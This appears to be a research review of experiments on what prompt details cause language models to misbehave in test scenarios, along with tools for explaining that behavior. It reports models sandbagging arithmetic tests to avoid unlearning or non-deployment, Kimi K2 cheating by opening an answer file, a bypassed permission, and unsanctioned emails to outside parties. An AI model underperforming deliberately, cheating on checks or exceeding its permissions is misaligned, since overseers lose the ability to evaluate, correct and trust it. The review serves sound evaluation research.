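For each run, the researchers set every factor at random, independently of the others. If they had instead written one scenario with a goal conflict and one without, and the first also happened to contain more irrelevant emails, either difference could have explained a change in behavior. With independent settings, the extra emails appear in about half of the runs with a conflict and about half of the runs without one, so they affect both averages equally. Every run also provides evidence about all 12 factors. The settings can combine in more than seven million ways, but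 the team needed only a random sample. They collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

To estimate each factor's effect, they fitted the equation

log-odds of the unsanctioned action = *b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂

where *b* is a baseline for the model and environment, and each *c* depends on the setting of one factor. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, since both double the odds. The researchers prefer it to percentage points because a change from 1% to 5% is far more striking than one from 50% to 54%.

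Stated goals, goal conflicts, and the instructions about misalignment and independence had the largest effects. Stated goals and goal conflicts each changed the rate of unsanctioned actions by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either clearly affected a particular model in a particular environment, it increased unsanctioned actions in 92% of cases. The date and the tag name had very little effect.

### Why the split depends on the list of factors

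To compare the two groups of factors, the team fitted the equation with only the strategic factors, only the non-strategic ones, all 12, and none. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be how much better the first three versions fit the data than the version with no factors. Then

strategic share = (*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*

The strategic factors' share is the average of two fractions. The first, *A*/*C*, is their contribution when they enter the equation first, and the second, (*C* − *B*)/*C*, is their contribution when they enter after the others. If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the fractions are 0.6 and 0.5, and the share is 0.55.

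The strategic share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most models. It did not clearly rise or fall with capability, although more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict. Results for six of the 23 models were inconclusive.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, notes that a different choice of factors might have given a different split. For example, if the team had replaced the date and the tag name with two instructions that had more influence, the strategic share would have fallen even with the same models. The effects of individual factors are therefore more informative than the split.

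Of the "non-strategic" factors, only the irrelevant content, the date and the tag name are incidental context in the sense used here. An instruction to avoid misaligned behavior is not, because it bears directly on whether a model misbehaves. Irrelevant content increased unsanctioned actions in Anthropic's models, reduced them in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. These differences would not be visible in an average over all the companies, just as the answers flipped by meaningless text were not visible in overall accuracy.

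Randomizing an environment's settings can show that a factor matters but not why. In one environment, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless there was a goal conflict, in which case they often asked the user for clarification first. Asking was counted as unsanctioned because time was short, but it may be reasonable when people disagree. It is also unclear why it made little difference whether the action would achieve anything. The models may not have been pursuing outcomes, or they may have missed the cue, which was often subtler than the paragraphs describing a conflict or threat.

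### Scenarios rewritten until the model misbehaves

In the first versions of the environments, the models typically never took the unsanctioned action, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite them. Such rewriting can make a detail look like a cause when it isn't one. Suppose a researcher starts with a scenario that includes a threat and keeps changing it until the model misbehaves. Some of those changes will have worked only with the scenario's exact wording, so almost any further edit, including removing the threat, will tend to lower the rate of misbehavior. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the model was protecting itself.

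The team reduced this risk by testing each revision on randomly chosen settings and models. This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but it doesn't make the environments typical of ordinary use. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test, and goal conflicts made them do so more often. Part of a conflict's effect on behavior could therefore come from the model's suspicion that the scenario is artificial.

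### A dispute over sandbagging

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. In a scenario adapted from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, the prompt states that the user wants to find out whether the model can be deployed. The model then reads a file stating that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget arithmetic. In the 2026 post *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson report that DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 did so in 31.6%. When the file described a penalty for low scores instead, only about 1% of runs produced a low score, so the arithmetic was not too hard.

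This behavior is consistent with trying to avoid the consequences, but R1's written reasoning suggested a different explanation. R1 often inferred that the user wanted to deploy it, that deployment required a low score, and that the user therefore wanted a low score.

To remove this ambiguity, the researchers made two edits, which Gerson and Aditya describe in a companion post. Both deleted the sentence about deployment and lengthened the file. One also labeled the consequences as a note for developers that models should ignore. The other moved them to a list of past changes, with a comment that the policies still applied but that models should not see them during testing. Sandbagging fell to about 6% and 4% in R1, and to zero in o3. Gerson and Aditya attribute both models' behavior almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted.

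A critic who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score would lead to unlearning or prevent deployment, but not when it would only cost points or cause someone to update a spreadsheet. One of the post's authors replied that confusion could produce the same pattern. If the prompt says the user wants to see whether the model can be deployed, only a consequence about deployment makes the user's wishes unclear.

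The critic then provided results for prompts without that sentence. With two of these prompts, o3's accuracy was still about 10 percentage points lower under the original consequence, while the trivial consequences had no significant effect. The author accepted that this answered the objection and said the post's conclusion about o3 had been too strong. The critic claimed only that concern about the consequences explains at least part of o3's sandbagging.

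### What each sandbagging edit can distinguish

Each of these edits leaves at least one other explanation open.

| Edit | Result | Remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add that the test should measure the model's maximum ability | R1 still sandbags in 35% of runs | R1 may treat the file as more important than the added sentence |
| Delete the deployment sentence and label the consequences as a developers' note | R1 about 6%, o3 0% | The label may work as an instruction to disregard the consequences |
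| Delete the deployment sentence and move the consequences to a list of changes | R1 about 4%, o3 0% | A model that dislikes the consequences may still obey once the developers' wishes are clear |
| Change the consequence to a trivial one | o3 stops sandbagging | Only deployment consequences conflict with a prompt about deployment |
| Change the consequence and delete the deployment sentence | o3 sandbags only for serious consequences | o3 may infer from the file alone that the user wants a model fit for deployment |

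A drop to zero shows that the ambiguity was necessary in that scenario, but it may not have been the only cause. Suppose o3 sandbags only if it wants to avoid the consequences and can also interpret its instructions as permitting a low score. Removing either condition brings the rate to zero, so a researcher who edits only the instructions will blame confusion, and one who edits only the consequences will blame the desire to avoid them. To detect that both are needed, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment, as the critic did in the last set of results.

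The critic also argued that some combination of edits will almost always make a misbehavior disappear, so its disappearance proves little. This concern is fair when edits are chosen after a long search. But Aditya and Gerson developed their edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they could not have selected them for their effect on o3.

The case for confusion is strong for R1, because its written reasoning and the effects of both edits support it. For o3, whose full reasoning the researchers could not read, the evidence favors a mixture of confusion and sensitivity to consequences.

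### Searching for the words responsible

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) uses an algorithm to find the relevant words, whereas the sandbagging edits started from a hypothesis. Like ContextCite, the algorithm removes parts of the prompt, but it generates new replies each time and uses a classifier to score them for a property such as negative sentiment. ContextCite measures the probability of one fixed reply. Under the classifier, two replies that share no words can count as the same behavior, and a word that affects only a reply's topic counts as relevant only if the topic affects the score.

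In one example, the researchers gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories were negative, but some were positive, so the researchers could not tell whether "horrible" mattered by comparing just one story generated with the word in the prompt and one generated without it. When they removed "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero, the threshold they had set, though many stories were still negative. If the goal had been to make very negative stories rare, the method would have returned a different explanation or none.

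The algorithm first replaces each word with underscores, one at a time, and generates several replies. If masking the word moves the score past the threshold, the word counts as an explanation. The algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skips any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. It can therefore detect two phrases that each make up for the other's absence, which leave-one-out misses.

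Testing each edit on too few replies can produce false explanations. In a test on political news, Goethals and colleagues looked for words whose removal left fewer than five of ten generated articles leaning right. Suppose a 12-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time, and no single word affects this. Each version with one word removed still has about a 17% chance of falling below the threshold, so about two of the 12 words will seem to explain the lean. At a true rate of 80%, the chance is below 1% per word. Retesting the selected words on newly generated articles would remove most of these false explanations.

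### Investigating unexpected behavior with CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) also automates the choice of behavior, using CHIVE, a system built by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program. CHIVE runs a target model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior and then tests 5 to 15 prompt edits per investigation. A separate model judges how well the results support the proposed explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

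In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. But the inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 26 of 30 responses Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong.

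That edit alone might mean that Gemma handles single letters better than longer names, so the investigator tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" also caused the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Since "multiplier" and "offset" are longer than "max" and "min", length can't explain the difference. The more likely cause is that the names suggest a range.

Other investigations traced behavior to a short phrase. A model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the prompt said "I love being accepted" instead, the story remained a comedy.

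The researchers rely on the measured effects of the edits and do not assume that CHIVE's written explanations are correct, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An edit counts as changing the behavior if it moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. With 30 responses per version, the difference between two rates has a standard deviation of at most 13 points, so chance very rarely produces a change of 50. An edit counted as not changing the behavior may still have a modest effect.

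Some edits change several things at once, and some behaviors shift for no apparent reason, as when a small rewording of the prompt leads the model to name a character Anna instead of Sarah. The team used language models to filter out these cases, but the main conclusions were the same with them included.

### Why tools that read activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help predict what an edit will do. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some versions of the test, it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes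 an activation in words.

None of the tools worked better than reading the conversation alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing each tool's instructions and settings, but the results did not improve.

The tools' output almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior itself, but the conversation already contained both. The predictor needed evidence of whether that part of the prompt caused the behavior, and the natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. For example, a list of what the activations represent, such as "max" and "min", random numbers and animation, doesn't identify which of them produced the error. The predictor had to guess from indirect clues,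 such as a concept appearing near the words where the behavior occurred.

Such clues sometimes helped. In the "max" and "min" case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between min and max, which pointed to the misreading. But in other cases the output misled the predictor or left out the relevant information, which canceled the gains.

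Earlier studies had found that such tools help expose hidden behavior that researchers had trained into a model. If a model is hiding a word, for example, an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt is a useful clue. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually part of the prompt, surrounded by other content that the model also represents.

The tools could only read activations, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that intervene in the model, or about circuits. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible predictor could be, since some effects may be unpredictable without a test. Most of the behaviors were simple, and more complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations.

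The way CHIVE finds causes may also favor the predictor without tools. The investigator model chose its edits without seeing any activations, so the dataset contains causes a model can guess from the text. This left little chance for a tool to show an advantage by revealing causes nobody would otherwise suspect. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behavior, though four cases are too few to settle the matter.

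### How Anthropic uses these tools

In a blog post on the study, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?*, the team writes that Anthropic often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The cards mostly use them to support claims about what a model believed, such as that it was legitimate to bypass a permission. Detecting such a belief can be valuable in itself, and investigators can focus on cases where the output is unusually specific or surprising.

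But such claims often imply something about what the model would have done otherwise. The claim that the model considered the bypass legitimate is reassuring mainly because it suggests that the model would have stopped had it known the bypass was forbidden. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that most case studies in system cards do not report what someone would conclude from the transcript alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

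### Training models to predict their own responses to edits

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B conversations, giving each model one of its own at a time, asked whether a certain edit would change the model's behavior, and trained it on the answer found by experiment.

Both models improved substantially on new CHIVE cases, including conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that the training had not covered. Their AUROCs on these cases were within 0.03 of the score Claude Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations. Both models also improved on a different task, where the prompt contains a hint such as a professor's opinion and the model must say whether its answer would change without the hint.

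The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. When the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. A model that could draw on information about its internal state should have been better at predicting itself than the other model was.

Training models to write a full explanation worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at saying when a hint had influenced it rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but they misled stronger models because they often contained specific, confident predictions that were wrong.

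Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had more success with models that had no such training. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people, such as patients who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar person, with and without the explanation. The measure of success was

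gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is 0.3. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanation was more useful than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

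The difference from CHIVE is probably due largely to the task. A prediction about heart disease depends on a short list of features that an explanation can easily mention, while a chatbot's reply has far more possible causes in the conversation. Most of the models making predictions were also small or medium-sized, and CHIVE's explanations helped weaker predictors too. A model's own explanation may be better because the same tendencies shape its answers and its explanations, even if it cannot observe its own computation.

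Some explanations were seriously misleading. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The edit showed that gender affected the choice, although the explanation hadn't mentioned it.

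### Edits that change more than intended

Few edits to a longer scenario isolate one factor as cleanly as swapping two words does. In another experiment by Aditya and Gerson, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and it could cheat by opening a file that contained the answer. It cheated in 76.8% of runs. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, the rate fell to 56.5%. But in its reasoning, the model also treated the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. The edit probably had two opposing effects, so the drop of about 20 percentage points may understate how much the test framing mattered.

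The effect of an edit can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In a third scenario, Kimi K2.5 is improving a funding pitch when it finds that the main client uses the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Moving the company to Sweden reduced this only to 59%. After the researchers had removed several other reasons to object, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. The move cut the odds of a warning by a factor of about 1.3 in the first case and 7.6 in the second. The equation in *Propensity Inference* adds up separate effects, so it would give a single average effect for the move, which would be inaccurate in both cases.

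The researchers also changed who would receive the email. Kimi warned the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29% and landlords in 11%. The researchers conclude that Kimi's main motive is ethical concern about the surveillance, since removing the ethically troubling details lowered the rate from 65% to 35%. They also conclude that the recipient's financial stake plays a part. The differences between recipients fit this second conclusion, but the recipients also differ in what they would normally expect to read in such an email. A better test would keep the type of recipient the same and change only the stake, for instance by comparing an investor who is about to sign with one who has already declined.

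Researchers can avoid unnatural edits by using real cases. Mayne and colleagues point out that changing a single entry in a patient's record can create a medically inconsistent patient, so they compare real people's records that differ in at most two features. These comparisons work well for testing whether an explanation predicts a model's answers. But when two features differ, researchers cannot tell from a changed answer which one mattered.

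For invented scenarios, Aditya and Gerson recommend reading the model's reasoning after each edit to check that it understood the change as intended. They also advise testing each suspected cause with several different edits. If the edits have different side effects, the suspected cause is the most likely reason for a result they all share. Their two sandbagging edits only partly meet this standard, because both deleted the same sentence and lengthened the same file.
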